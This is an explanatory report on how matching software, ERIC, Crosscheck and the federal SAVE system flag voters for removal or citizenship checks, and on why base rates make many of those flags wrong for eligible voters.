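# Risks and safeguards for AI tools used in election administration

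## Where software makes decisions in an election office

Election administration is the work of registering voters, issuing ballots, counting them and confirming the result. In the United States, state and local governments do most of it, within limits set by a few federal laws. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) reports 6,461 local jurisdictions and 211 million active registered voters for the November 2024 election. Staff could not check that many records by eye, so offices rely on software to pick out registrations that look out of date, envelope signatures that look wrong and ballot marks that a machine cannot read.

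The output of such a tool is usually a flag that a record, signature or ballot needs a closer look. A flag is not a finding that anything is wrong. If officials treat it as one, or the voter hears of it too late to respond, an eligible voter can lose a registration or a ballot because of an ordinary database error. An official or activist who wants to keep certain people from voting can cause the same harm deliberately by choosing which lists to compare and how loose a match to accept.

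### One voter's path through the software

A voter who moves to a new county may register while getting a driver's license there. Motor vehicle departments are the largest single source of registrations, with 32.2% of the 103.5 million transactions that states received between the 2022 and 2024 registration deadlines. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires each state to keep one computerized voter list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration* (2026), applicants must supply a driver's license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, and the state assigns a number to anyone who has neither. The software then decides whether the number matches government records and whether the applicant is new or already on the list at an old address. A registrar can overrule both decisions, and the state must tell the applicant the outcome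 of the application.

Her record then enters voter list maintenance, the routine work of adding, correcting and removing entries on the register. Officials compare the register with outside lists. Protect Democracy's *Voter rolls, explained* names the Postal Service's change-of-address file, the Social Security death file, federal naturalization records and the data that states share through ERIC, a membership organization. The software decides whether a person on one of those lists is the voter. If a match indicates that she has moved away, the office mails her a notice with a reply card, and she can correct a mistake by returning the card or by voting.

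States sent 38.8 million of these notices between the 2022 general election and the month before the 2024 one, according to corrected figures in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note* (2026). In the places that reported outcomes, 68.9% of notices were neither answered by the voter nor returned by the post office as undeliverable. Over roughly the same period, states removed 21.3 million registrations. The reasons included an unanswered notice and two missed federal elections (33.5%), a move out of the jurisdiction (30.8%), a death (about 22%) and a duplicate record (8.1%).

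Suppose our voter stays on the register and votes by mail, as 46.8 million people did in 2024. Software selects the ballot for her address. When she returns the envelope, the office may have to verify her signature by comparing it with the ones on file. In offices that automate signature verification, a program scores how similar the signatures are. Envelopes that score high enough pass, and staff review the rest and can still accept them. If staff don't accept a signature, many states let the voter "cure" the problem, or fix it so that the ballot counts. In 2024, offices counted 98.8% of returned mail ballots. About 1.5%, or roughly 700,000 ballots, went through a cure process for various reasons.

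The next step is the scanner, which 86.4% of jurisdictions use. It measures how much ink is in each voting target and decides whether that counts as a vote. When it cannot decide with confidence, people look at the ballot and decide, a procedure called adjudication. Other marks go straight into the count, and tabulation software adds them up.

Election officials check that count before and after the election. Of the states and territories that the U.S. Election Assistance Commission surveyed, 52 test their equipment for logic and accuracy, and 40 audit the tabulation afterwards. Only 17 reported a risk-limiting audit, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to keep the chance of confirming a wrong outcome within a limit set in advance. Software may draw the sample and calculate when the auditors can stop, but the paper ballots take precedence over the machine count.

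A hand audit can correct a scanner's mistake because the ballot still exists, but it cannot help a voter who never received a ballot because their name was removed from the register in the spring.

### Matching, fixed rules and trained models

Database matching, or record linkage, means deciding whether entries in two lists refer to the same person. A program compares names, birth dates, addresses and any identifying numbers both lists contain, and reports a match when enough of them agree. Errors come largely from the data, for example when two people share a name and a birthday, a clerk mistypes a digit, or one list is years behind the other.

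A fixed rule is an instruction that someone wrote, such as "set aside any envelope without a signature" or "count an oval once ink covers a certain share of it." Anyone who reads the rule can work out what it will do, and a bad rule will make the same mistake every time.

Developers of a trained model give the program examples, such as pairs of genuine and forged signatures, instead of writing the criterion themselves. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores separate one group from the other. Reviewers can learn little about how often such a program errs by reading its code, so they have to test it on cases where they know the answer. Chatbots and drafting tools are also trained models. Products often combine methods; for instance, a model may score how similar two records are, while a fixed rule sets which scores count as a match.

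Several of the most disputed election tools do not use machine learning. SAVE, the federal system for checking immigration and citizenship status, looks people up in government databases. Lo (2026) reported for NPR in *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* that SAVE had erroneously flagged U.S. citizens who were eligible to vote. An eligible voter who gets a letter because of such a flag has to respond before a deadline, whether a neural network or a database lookup produced it. In both cases, the election office has to know how often the flags are wrong and who checks them. An assessment confined to machine learning would leave out the tools at the center of current disputes over voter removal. The kind of tool does affect the remedy, since officials can publish a rule and correct a database, while a model needs testing.

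Differing definitions also explain why accounts of AI in elections disagree so much, and why conflicting accounts can both be right. *AI and Core Electoral Processes* (Deepak P, Simoes and MacCarthaigh, 2023) limits the term to machine learning and data analytics, excludes rule-based systems and voting machines, and finds hardly any use of AI in the core work of running elections. UNDP's *From Promise to Practice* (2026) counts pattern detection, ballot reading and biometric systems as AI, and so describes election authorities as long-standing users.

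In 2023, Deepak P and colleagues expected election offices to adopt record linkage to find duplicate and stale entries, and outlier detection to pick out "atypical" ones for manual scrutiny. They also expected the tools to be biased toward removal. A voter list contains stale entries but not the eligible people who are missing from it, so software that works from the list will find people to remove more easily than people to add. The same argument applies to a simple database match.

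### How many offices use AI

The *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that 16% of local election officials in the United States said they used AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024. The figure is sometimes misattributed to Arizona State University's AI and elections clinic. The center emailed 8,760 officials between January 27 and February 26, 2026, and 834 responded. It weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction. The reported margin of error is three percentage points, which does not account for possible differences between the officials who responded and the roughly 90% who did not.

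Most of this use is clerical. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) lists social media content, press releases and graphics as the most common products, and reports that the share of officials using AI has doubled since 2025. Some offices have gone slightly beyond clerical work, using AI for the poll-worker staffing and early-vote forecasts that the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI Case Studies* (2026) describes. The share of officials who wanted government guidance on AI rose from 31% in 2024 to 46%, and AI vendors had already approached 19% of officials.

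The 16% is probably a poor measure of how much software decides. It counts officials who say they use AI, and someone who runs a monthly match against the change-of-address file may well say they don't. In other regions, the reported uses are more directly involved in the vote itself. Election bodies in Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Balkans told International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, that they use AI for voter authentication and results management as well as for chatbots. International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* describes these uses as still limited.

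Researchers at Georgetown University distinguish public-facing tools from back-office tools that voters may never see. One of the researchers, Lia Merivaki, gives an example of the back-office danger in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*. An office could use AI to find voter records with missing information and write to those people to verify that they are citizens. Merivaki says this seems sound but violates federal law and risks intimidating eligible voters, because data entry errors are very common in these records.

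### Why an accurate tool can flag mostly eligible voters

A false positive is an eligible voter, genuine signature or valid ballot that a tool flags as suspect. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the problem the tool looks for is in the whole population.

A hypothetical state has 5,000,000 registered voters, of whom 500, or one in 10,000, are ineligible. The state buys a tool that correctly flags 99% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the eligible ones.

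- Ineligible voters flagged: 0.99 × 500 = 495
- Eligible voters flagged: 0.001 × 4,999,500 ≈ 5,000
- Precision: 495 ÷ (495 + 5,000) ≈ 9%

Ten of every eleven people on the resulting list are eligible, but the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 99.9% of voters correctly.

If 50,000 of the voters were ineligible, the same tool would flag 49,500 of them and 4,950 eligible voters, and its precision would rise to 91%. This is why a match that works tolerably for one purpose can be dangerous for another. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) point out in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* that voters move often, whereas audits have found very few noncitizens on the rolls.

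An office can also move the threshold, the score at which a tool's decision changes. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more ineligible voters. For half the flags in the first example to be right, the error rate among eligible voters would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, while the tool still caught as many ineligible voters.

Writing to everyone on the list helps only if the office does not treat a missing reply as proof that a voter is ineligible. If the 5,000 eligible voters ignored their letters at the 68.9% rate of recent confirmation notices, about 3,400 would not reply, roughly seven for each ineligible voter on the list. The real rate might be lower, since many of those notices were routine mailings to every voter and a letter that threatens removal may get more attention, but some eligible voters would still not reply.

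### What federal law requires before a removal

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) governs the removal of registered voters in 44 states and Washington, D.C. The other six states are exempt because, when the Act took effect, they had no registration requirement or let people register on Election Day. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, allows a state to remove a voter from the rolls for federal elections at the voter's request, on death, after a change of residence, or, where state law so provides, for a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. Failure to vote is not enough by itself. Any program to keep the rolls accurate must be "uniform, nondiscriminatory" and comply with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Using a tool to check only voters with foreign-sounding names would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

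The Act sets out a slow procedure for suspected moves. If the voter confirms in writing a move out of the jurisdiction, the office can cancel the registration at once. Otherwise, it must send a forwardable notice with a prepaid return card. It may remove the voter only if the card does not come back and the voter does not vote, or appear to vote, through the second federal general election after the notice. A voter who ignored a notice dated March 2025 would stay on the rolls until after the November 2028 election. The researchers Swift and Loving note that states label such records "inactive" or an equivalent term, but the voter remains registered. A voter whose record wrongly shows a move can vote at the old polling place by affirming, orally or in writing, that they still live at the same address.

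The Act also requires states to keep records of these programs for at least two years and open them to the public. The records must list everyone who was sent a notice and whether each person responded. Outsiders can use those lists to look for a tool's mistakes.

A state must finish any program to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. After that, it may still correct records and remove voters who ask to be removed, have died, or are ineligible because of a conviction or incapacity. The deadline gives voters removed by mistake time to get back on the rolls.

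According to Morse and colleagues, the Act sets no standard of evidence for noncitizenship and no specific procedure for voters flagged as noncitizens. They see a mismatch in the protections, because officials must wait years to act on good evidence that a voter has moved, while an eligible citizen flagged as a noncitizen can face cancellation with far less protection. States also dispute whether the 90-day ban applies to removing suspected noncitizens. In 2024 Virginia ordered daily removals of people who could not verify their citizenship to the motor vehicle department, starting on the first day of the 90-day period. Lower courts found a likely violation, but the Supreme Court, without explanation, let the program continue. Lo reports that the program removed eligible voters.

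Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio now argue that the ban does not cover noncitizens and that their removals are individualized, not systematic. The second argument may matter more for software. If a nightly database match counts as individualized because a clerk processes the results one at a time, the ban would cover little automated removal. A federal appeals panel rejected Arizona's arguments in 2025. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026), where it will consider whether the Act stops Arizona from canceling noncitizens' registrations under such a program within the 90 days. A decision is likely in 2027.

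## Matching voter records to find people who moved, died or registered twice

Americans move often and rarely tell their election office. About 28.2 million people, 8.7% of the population, moved in 2022, but voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6% of removals from the voter rolls between 2022 and 2024, according to Morse and colleagues. In a 2008 survey, one voter in four wrongly believed that election officials or the Postal Service would update their registration automatically. Election offices therefore search for movers in lists that other agencies built for other purposes. The Postal Service's change-of-address file, which 38 states use, contains no birth dates, and one form can cover a whole household. Some people file a form only to have their mail forwarded for a few months.

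Software can match a voter to someone else's record, or identify the right person but get their current address wrong. Both mistakes have put eligible voters on removal lists, and they need different remedies.

### How software scores a match

Record linkage starts with cleaning the data. The program puts names and dates into one format and treats "Bill" and "William" as possible versions of the same name. It also has to catch placeholder birthdates, because election officials sometimes enter the first of a month when the real date is missing. Two records with a January 1 birthday may therefore match only because both lack the real date. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found first-of-the-month birthdays on 14% of the records of people who voted in 2012, about four times the expected share.

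Next, the program limits which pairs it compares. If two states have 5 million voters each, there are 25 trillion possible pairs. Comparing only records with the same birth year greatly reduces that number, but the program will miss a true match if a clerk mistyped the year. Carefully designed systems make several passes, each with a different restriction.

The program then scores each remaining pair field by field. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Typing errors and name changes keep *m* below 1.

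- Weight if the field agrees: log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)
- Weight if the field disagrees: log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

The program adds up the weights, and each additional point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person. Agreement on sex adds at most one point, because about half of unrelated pairs also agree. Agreement on birth date adds about 14 points if voters' ages span 50 years, which allows about 18,250 possible dates. Agreement on the last four digits of a Social Security number adds about 13. Agreement on a name adds more points the rarer the name is, about 12 if one voter in 5,000 has it and about 20 if one in a million does.

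A pair of records needs a high score because nearly all possible pairs belong to different people. Suppose two lists of 5 million people each have 100,000 people in common. Only one pair in 250 million is then a true match, so each pair effectively starts 28 points behind. Agreement on the common name and the birth date adds about 26 points, for a 25% chance that the records belong to the same person. With the rare name, the chance is above 98%. If the common-name pair also agrees on the Social Security digits, the odds of a match rise to more than 3,000 to one.

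Finally, the office sets a threshold for accepting a match, and sometimes a lower one for rejecting it, with staff reviewing the pairs in between. Eligible voters are at risk from a loose threshold when the purpose is removal, and from a strict one when a state checks new applications against government records. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of matching methods, describes Georgia's "exact match" law, under which a typing error or a different spelling could put a registration on hold. The review cites research showing that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

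Some trained matchers set their weights by estimating *m* and *u* from the lists themselves. Others learn from pairs that people have labeled as matches or non-matches, and can account for relationships between fields that the basic formula treats as independent. Training cannot separate two people if the lists contain only the same name and birth date for both. A good test result also may not carry over to a new task. Goel and colleagues cite research in which errors rose as the share of people on both lists fell from 50% to 20%. In a search for people who voted twice, that share is below 1%.

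### Strangers with the same name and birthday

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two states have the same first and last name. They form one million cross-state pairs (1,000 × 1,000). With 18,250 equally likely birth dates, about 55 of those pairs will share a birth date by chance. In the example above, only about 20 people with that name would be on both lists, so matching on name and birth date would produce roughly three pairs of strangers for every true match. If the name were ten times as common in both states, there would be 100 times as many chance matches.

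Different people share a name and birth date more often than they would if birth dates were evenly spread, because names go in and out of fashion and some are tied to particular dates. Goel and colleagues found that voters named June were often born in June and that many named Josefina were born on March 19, their name day. They accounted for these patterns when estimating how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election.

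Their data came from a commercial national voter file with 126 million records of votes cast. After they dropped records with doubtful birth dates and seven states with poor data, 763,133 pairs of vote records shared a first name, last name and birth date. The researchers sorted voters into groups with the same full name and birth year, then subtracted the matches that chance would produce in each group. If a group contains *c* possible pairs, *d* of them share a birthday, and *s* is the probability that two different people in it share one, the estimate is:

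Double votes = (*d* − *c* × *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The total was 21,724, so about 97% of the matching pairs were different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the estimate was about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters. An older method that adjusted less for the changing popularity of names would have given an estimate about ten times as large from the same records.

Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because the estimate doesn't account for people wrongly recorded as having voted. A North Carolina legislator, Charles Jeter, once appeared to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. In Philadelphia, the researchers found that the electronic file showed a vote for 1% of the registrations with no vote in the paper poll books. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000. An error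 rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

### What Crosscheck's matches contained

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, which no longer operates, gave states lists of registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date. It compared more than 45 million registrations in 2012. Goel and colleagues asked every participating state for its results, but only Iowa could show whether the last four Social Security digits were missing, the same or different.

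Crosscheck had sent Iowa 100,140 pairs before the 2012 election. In 65% of them, at least one record lacked the digits, so an official could not easily tell whether the pair was one person or two. The researchers combined the other pairs with voting records:

| Pairs with digits in both records | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digits agree, so probably one person | 25,987 | 34,189 |
| — both registrations used to vote | 7 | 9 |
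| — only the older registration used to vote | 2,542 | 2,018 |
| Digits differ, so probably two people | 8,913 | 14,766 |

About a quarter of the 2012 pairs were two different people, and the share rose to 30% in 2014. Even correct matches could put legitimate votes at risk. Crosscheck's guide recommended canceling the older registration when the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. In 2012, canceling the older registration in every pair with matching digits would have prevented seven double votes and put 2,542 apparently legitimate votes at risk, more than 300 for each double vote prevented. In 2014, the ratio was about 224 to one. Some of those voters might have noticed in time and registered again, and Iowa's pairs are not a random sample of the country. But the rule would still do more harm than good if double voting were ten times as common.

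The rule fails because the older registration is not always the abandoned one. Some states record the date a voter first registered, while others record the date of the latest change. Someone who registers in Iowa, moves away and comes back may vote on the original Iowa registration, even though the abandoned one in the other state has a later date.

Indiana nevertheless passed a law with a similar rule that didn't require the digits to match. If officials had canceled the older registration in every 2012 pair in the table, including those with different digits, they would have endangered about 5,700 legitimate votes to prevent the same seven double votes. A federal appeals court blocked Indiana's use of Crosscheck data for immediate removals in 2019.

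### How ERIC works

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) compares more information about each voter. Seven states founded it in 2012, and ERIC now lists 27 states and Washington, D.C., as members. According to ERIC's *FAQ*, each member submits its voter file and motor vehicle records at least every 60 days. Before sending the data, members turn sensitive identifiers such as Social Security numbers into irreversible codes that software can still compare.

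ERIC adds federal death records and runs matching software from Senzing. ERIC's *Tech and Security Brief* (2020) describes a database of name variations, a method that tolerates small differences in dates, and a way of linking two records through a third. For example, two voter records may contain too little to confirm a match until the mailing address on a driver's license record connects them. ERIC says that matching improves as more records about a person accumulate. But a wrong link can also cause further errors, because the software may then treat two people as one in later comparisons.

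ERIC sends its members separate reports on people who seem to have moved within the state, moved to another member state, registered twice in the same state or died. By July 31, 2026, it had identified 30.9 million out-of-date records from in-state moves, 14.5 million from cross-state moves, 1.4 million duplicates and about 677,000 deaths. Members must contact the people on the mover reports, but they may remove voters on the death report directly, and the federal notice-and-wait procedure does not cover deaths. A false death match is therefore especially dangerous, and an office should require stronger evidence of identity before it acts on a death match.

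ERIC also compares driver's license records with the voter file to find people who may be eligible but have not registered. Its 2020 reports identified more than 17 million of them.

### Wisconsin's list of suspected movers

ERIC's agreement with its members bars them from giving researchers the names it flags, so outsiders normally cannot measure its error rate. An unusual decision in Wisconsin allowed Huber, Meredith and colleagues to work around this restriction in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021).

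In October 2017, ERIC gave Wisconsin the names of 341,855 registered voters who might have moved. The state mailed each of them a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they still lived at the same address. Wisconsin, which is exempt from the National Voter Registration Act, took the other 335,702 off the rolls. Some of them came to vote in the February 2018 primary. The state restored 12,133 registrations that it thought ERIC had probably flagged wrongly, and printed most of the remaining names in separate poll books for the next three elections. Voters in those books could vote after signing to confirm that they still lived at the old address.

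Poll books are public in Wisconsin. The researchers collected them from a random sample of precincts and compared 60,145 of the names with the state's voter files from before and after the elections. They estimated that about 4% of the people in the books voted in 2018 at the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. This is a minimum because the method cannot detect people who stayed at the same address but did not vote. Among people in the books who did vote, the figure was about 9%, which the researchers consider a likely upper bound because a vote at a new address is harder to trace.

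Neither percentage includes the voters who returned the postcard or whose registrations the state restored early. Adding those voters brings the apparent false positives to about 28,000, or 8% of the people ERIC originally flagged. Most of the flags were right, or at least no evidence contradicts them.

Many of the mistakes involved the correct person. State officials found voters who had registered a car at a business address or a vacation home, and students who had obtained a license while living at college. Other flags came from a post office box or from two agencies spelling a street name differently.

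The errors affected minority registrants more often than white registrants. Based on estimates of each person's race, about 6.5% of minority registrants in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white registrants. Differences in turnout did not explain the gap. Among people who voted under their original registration number, more than 21% of Black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters did so at the flagged address, compared with about 10% of white voters.

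Huber and colleagues expected apartment buildings to account for much of this gap, since agencies often write unit numbers differently. The buildings did not, perhaps because the state had already restored some registrations with mismatched unit numbers. The researchers suspect that frequent moves make the latest address harder to identify, but they had no data on earlier moves. The gap shrank by about a third when they compared people within the same municipality. A separate analysis in The Guardian, *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters*, also found that residents of non-white and low-income zip codes were more likely to be falsely flagged.

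Huber and colleagues argue that any workable method will remove some voters wrongly unless it leaves many outdated entries in place, and they do not conclude that states should abandon ERIC. They object to treating a failure to reply as confirmation that a voter has moved. The post office returned 83,743 of Wisconsin's postcards as undeliverable, which is some evidence of a move. Another 251,959 people did not reply, and the state removed them anyway.

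### What states use after leaving ERIC

In 2022, ERIC produced list maintenance reports for 31 states and Washington, D.C. By 2025 the number of states had fallen to 21, and the number of cross-state movers in the reports had dropped from 2.4 million to about 642,000. When states leave, the reports also become less complete for the states that stay, because ERIC cannot detect a new registration in a state that does not share its data.

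Some of the departing states have made agreements with individual states. NPR's *GOP-led states that left ERIC are searching for replacements* (2023) reports that Alabama promoted such agreements and its use of federal data. ERIC members already had access to the same federal data, and ERIC also matches their records on unique identifiers, which gives officials more confidence in acting on the results. An agreement that covers only names and birth dates would have the same problem as Crosscheck. Connecting all 50 states and Washington, D.C., with one another would also take 1,275 agreements. *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC* (Manion and Kimball, 2026) identifies poor communication with local election officials as a further difficulty.

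Commercial data is another substitute. America First Policy Institute's *Finish the Fight* describes examples from West Virginia and Texas, neither of which is on ERIC's current member list. West Virginia worked with the credit bureau Experian and mailed confirmation notices to 16,000 registrants for whom Experian had a newer address. Of those notices, 25% came back as undeliverable. Tarrant County, Texas, has a 2025 contract with Thomson Reuters for a service that searches public and commercial records.

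### How aggressively to clean the rolls

The institute, a conservative policy group, argues that federal law still relies on the tools of 1993. The postal change-of-address file depends on people filing a form, and the federal death index often omits recent deaths. In a federal pilot study that the institute cites, Experian found newer addresses for 7% to 22% of registrants, compared with 2% to 7% for the postal file. The institute says better data would reduce undeliverable ballots and make lawsuits and mass challenges by activists less necessary.

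Those percentages measure how many leads the data produces, whether or not the leads are right. Orange County, California, which began working with Experian in 2010, found 401,000 conflicting addresses over eight years. Voters confirmed about 74,000 moves, or 18%. Many of the others may also have moved, but the county could not tell because they didn't reply. An old debt or a relative's bill might link someone's name to an address where they don't vote.

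Supporters of more active clean-up also say that states must compare records to catch double voting. J. Christian Adams, a lawyer who campaigns for stricter list maintenance, makes this argument in NCSL's *More withdrawals from voter data group ERIC likely*. Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* adds that some states do nothing with the match reports they receive. Both points are reasonable arguments for joining ERIC, but they don't justify canceling a registration because of a match. In Iowa's 2012 data, the Social Security digits confirmed nearly 26,000 duplicate registrations, but only seven pairs produced two votes.

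Caution about removing voters has a drawback, because it leaves outdated entries on the list. Michigan had 8.2 million registered voters in 2022 but only 7.6 million residents old enough to vote. Morse and colleagues explain that about 11% of the people on the list were still going through the slow federal removal process. The surplus is legal and mostly harmless, but it looks suspicious, and activists use such figures to claim fraud. An outdated entry may also mean that someone has moved and is not yet registered at the new address.

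How much evidence an election office needs therefore depends on what it does after a match. A letter asking a voter to confirm an address does little harm if the match is wrong, so offices can send one on fairly weak evidence. Cancelling a registration requires much stronger evidence, especially close to an election or in a state where voters cannot register again at the polls.

### Testing a proposed compromise

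Morse and colleagues wrote their 2025 framework for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, and the center's task force of 41 election officials endorsed it. Several of its proposals would reduce the errors in the Iowa and Wisconsin cases, but one could make them worse.

Their most practical idea is to copy missing Social Security digits from driver's license records into the voter file. Only 66% of Wyoming's voter records include the last four digits, and one Iowa county has full or partial numbers for 56%. Colorado, which combines the two sources, has them for 99.4%. Copying the digits would settle most of the cases that Crosscheck left unresolved, but it would also put more sensitive data in election databases, so states would need to limit who could see it.

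The framework suggests that a match should require a name, a birth date and at least one more identifier, such as the Social Security digits or a current or previous address. The digits are safer, because a shared address can make two relatives with the same name look more like one voter. Goel and colleagues found seven states with many pairs of voters who shared a name, birth date and address, and they suspect that many were fathers and sons whose records wrongly showed the same birth date.

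Morse and colleagues also want Congress to let officials act faster when the evidence is strong, such as a verified match on name, birth date and Social Security digits. But a match on those fields doesn't show where the voter lives now. All 2,542 of the Iowa voters whom the cancellation rule would have endangered in 2012 had matching digits, and Wisconsin's errors included people whom ERIC had identified correctly. Congress could avoid this by setting separate standards for identity and for a recent move. The framework calls for uniform definitions of dates and recent activity, which officials would need before they could judge which address is current. Until officials have those definitions, a shorter waiting period would remove the protection that catches this error.

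Another proposal would require officials to update a voter's registration, instead of canceling it, when they find a new address in the same state. In 2022, 24.3% of people who moved went to a different county in the same state, and 17.3% went to another state. A wrong update can still send a ballot to the wrong place, but the voter stays registered and the mistake is easier to fix. A study in Orange County estimated that automatic updates increased turnout among movers by almost six percentage points. Morse, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *The State of Voter Registration Research* that policies work best when the government, not the voter, has to start the update.

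Where doubt remains, offices could write to both addresses. Orange County tried this in 2010 with voters who had no recent activity, and those voters were far more likely to answer a notice sent to the address Experian found. A notice to the old address gives someone who never moved a chance to object.

The framework would also require interstate programs to document their matching methods and publish summary statistics on matches and outreach. That would make the programs easier to audit, but auditors could not tell from the number of matches how many were wrong. Researchers could estimate Wisconsin's error rate only because they could follow individual voters from the flagged list to the polls. Morse and colleagues suggest changing federal privacy law to let states release list maintenance records for individual voters with sensitive fields removed, which would make similar checks possible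 elsewhere.

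## Checking citizenship against federal records

Researchers could count Wisconsin's mistakes because they could track which suspected movers voted. Nobody has published a comparable count for SAVE, the federal system that flags voters as possible noncitizens, although states have used it to check more than 65 million voters since May 2025.

The United States keeps no register of its citizens, so software that checks citizenship has to infer it from files that agencies built for other purposes, such as paying pensions or issuing green cards. Many of those files show a person's status as of the day a clerk created them.

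### What the 2025 overhaul added

SAVE originated in a 1986 law that required the federal government to build a system for verifying immigration status. Benefit offices used it to look up foreign-born applicants one at a time, and states began using it to check voters in 2005. According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), users had to enter a number from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), such as an immigrant's alien registration number. States often don't know that number, and people born as citizens don't have one.

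DHS began rebuilding the system in April 2025, with help from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* that the main changes let states check voters in bulk and added the records of citizens born in the United States through a new link to Social Security data. DHS also made the service free and urged states to upload their entire voter lists.

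The Justice Department's application sets out how a check now works:

1. The state uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date and a full or partial Social Security number, or a DHS number.
2. SAVE looks for the person in Social Security records, which may show whether the person is a citizen and whether the person has died.
3. If the details match but do not confirm a living citizen, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems. It does this only when it has a DHS number, either from the state or from the Social Security record.
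4. If that search does not confirm citizenship, an analyst reviews the case by hand and may look at paper files.
5. If the analyst cannot confirm it either, SAVE tells the state to ask the voter for proof or to supply more information.

The larger scale of the checks matters as much as the new data. Under the old system, a state could look up only voters for whom it had an immigration number, and noncitizens are relatively common in that group. Noncitizens are very rare on a full voter list, so most of the people flagged can be citizens.

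### How a citizen comes back unconfirmed

When a woman immigrates at 25 and gets a Social Security number, Social Security correctly records her as a noncitizen. If she becomes a citizen at 35 and registers to vote, the immigration service has a record of her naturalization, but Social Security may not, because its file changes only when she or another agency reports the new status.

Her state then uploads her name, birth date and the last four digits of her Social Security number. SAVE finds her record, but it lists the wrong citizenship status. SAVE automatically searches for her naturalization record only if the state or Social Security can supply her DHS number. That search should find the record, but it can fail if she naturalized very recently or if the two agencies spell her name differently.

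People who gained citizenship through their parents are harder to confirm. A foreign-born child with a green card generally becomes a citizen automatically when a parent naturalizes, as long as the child is under 18 and lives in the United States with that parent. The child need not apply or take an oath, and many families never request a certificate. The child's immigration file can therefore list the child as a permanent resident for decades afterward. To correct the file, an analyst would have to find the parent's file and compare the dates. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, acknowledges that the system cannot verify some categories of foreign-born citizens.

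Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a U.S. citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalized. SAVE flagged him after Texas uploaded its voter list. He did not reply in time to a letter demanding proof of citizenship and lost his registration. Joffe-Block reports that he later renewed his passport, showed it to county officials, and got back on the rolls in time to vote in the spring 2026 primary and runoff.

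SAVE identified Nel correctly but had the wrong information about his citizenship. Stricter matching, the remedy for many of the errors in the old Crosscheck program, would therefore not have helped him.

### Why a low flag rate proves little

In April 2026, USCIS said that states had checked more than 60 million voters and that SAVE had flagged 21,000 as potential noncitizens. By September, SAVE had flagged 28,635 of 65 million voters checked in 26 states, according to a government Supreme Court filing cited in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one flag for every 2,270 voters.

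The low rate does put a ceiling on the harm, since SAVE cannot have wrongly flagged more than 28,635 of these voters as noncitizens. It does not show how many of the flags are right. Two hypothetical splits of the same total give very different answers:

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noncitizens flagged | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Citizens flagged | 3,635 | 23,635 |
| Precision | 87% | 17% |
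| Share of all voters flagged | 0.044% | 0.044% |

Even in the second case, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only one voter in 2,750. But that average would include tens of millions of people born in the United States, who have little risk of being wrongly flagged because of an outdated immigration file. If one voter in ten were a foreign-born citizen, and all the errors fell on that group, SAVE would have wrongly flagged one in 275 of them.

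The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued over the overhaul, told the Supreme Court that the government had not released an error rate. Without one, a state cannot judge how far to trust a flag. Investigating each flagged voter individually is a reasonable use of staff time if 87% of flags are right, but if only 17% are, the office will mostly be demanding documents from citizens.

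DHS could measure precision by asking states to report what happened to each flagged voter. The reports would have to separate people who never replied from people whom officials confirmed as noncitizens. Otherwise DHS would count a voter such as Nel, whom a county removed after the tool flagged him, as a correct flag.

### What happened in Texas

Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and received 2,724 flags, about one for every 6,600 voters. In October 2025 the state sent the flagged names to its counties, which mailed notices asking for documentary proof of citizenship. Recipients had 30 days to reply before the county canceled their registration. Under Texas law, voters who lose their registration this way can have it reinstated immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an election office or a polling place.

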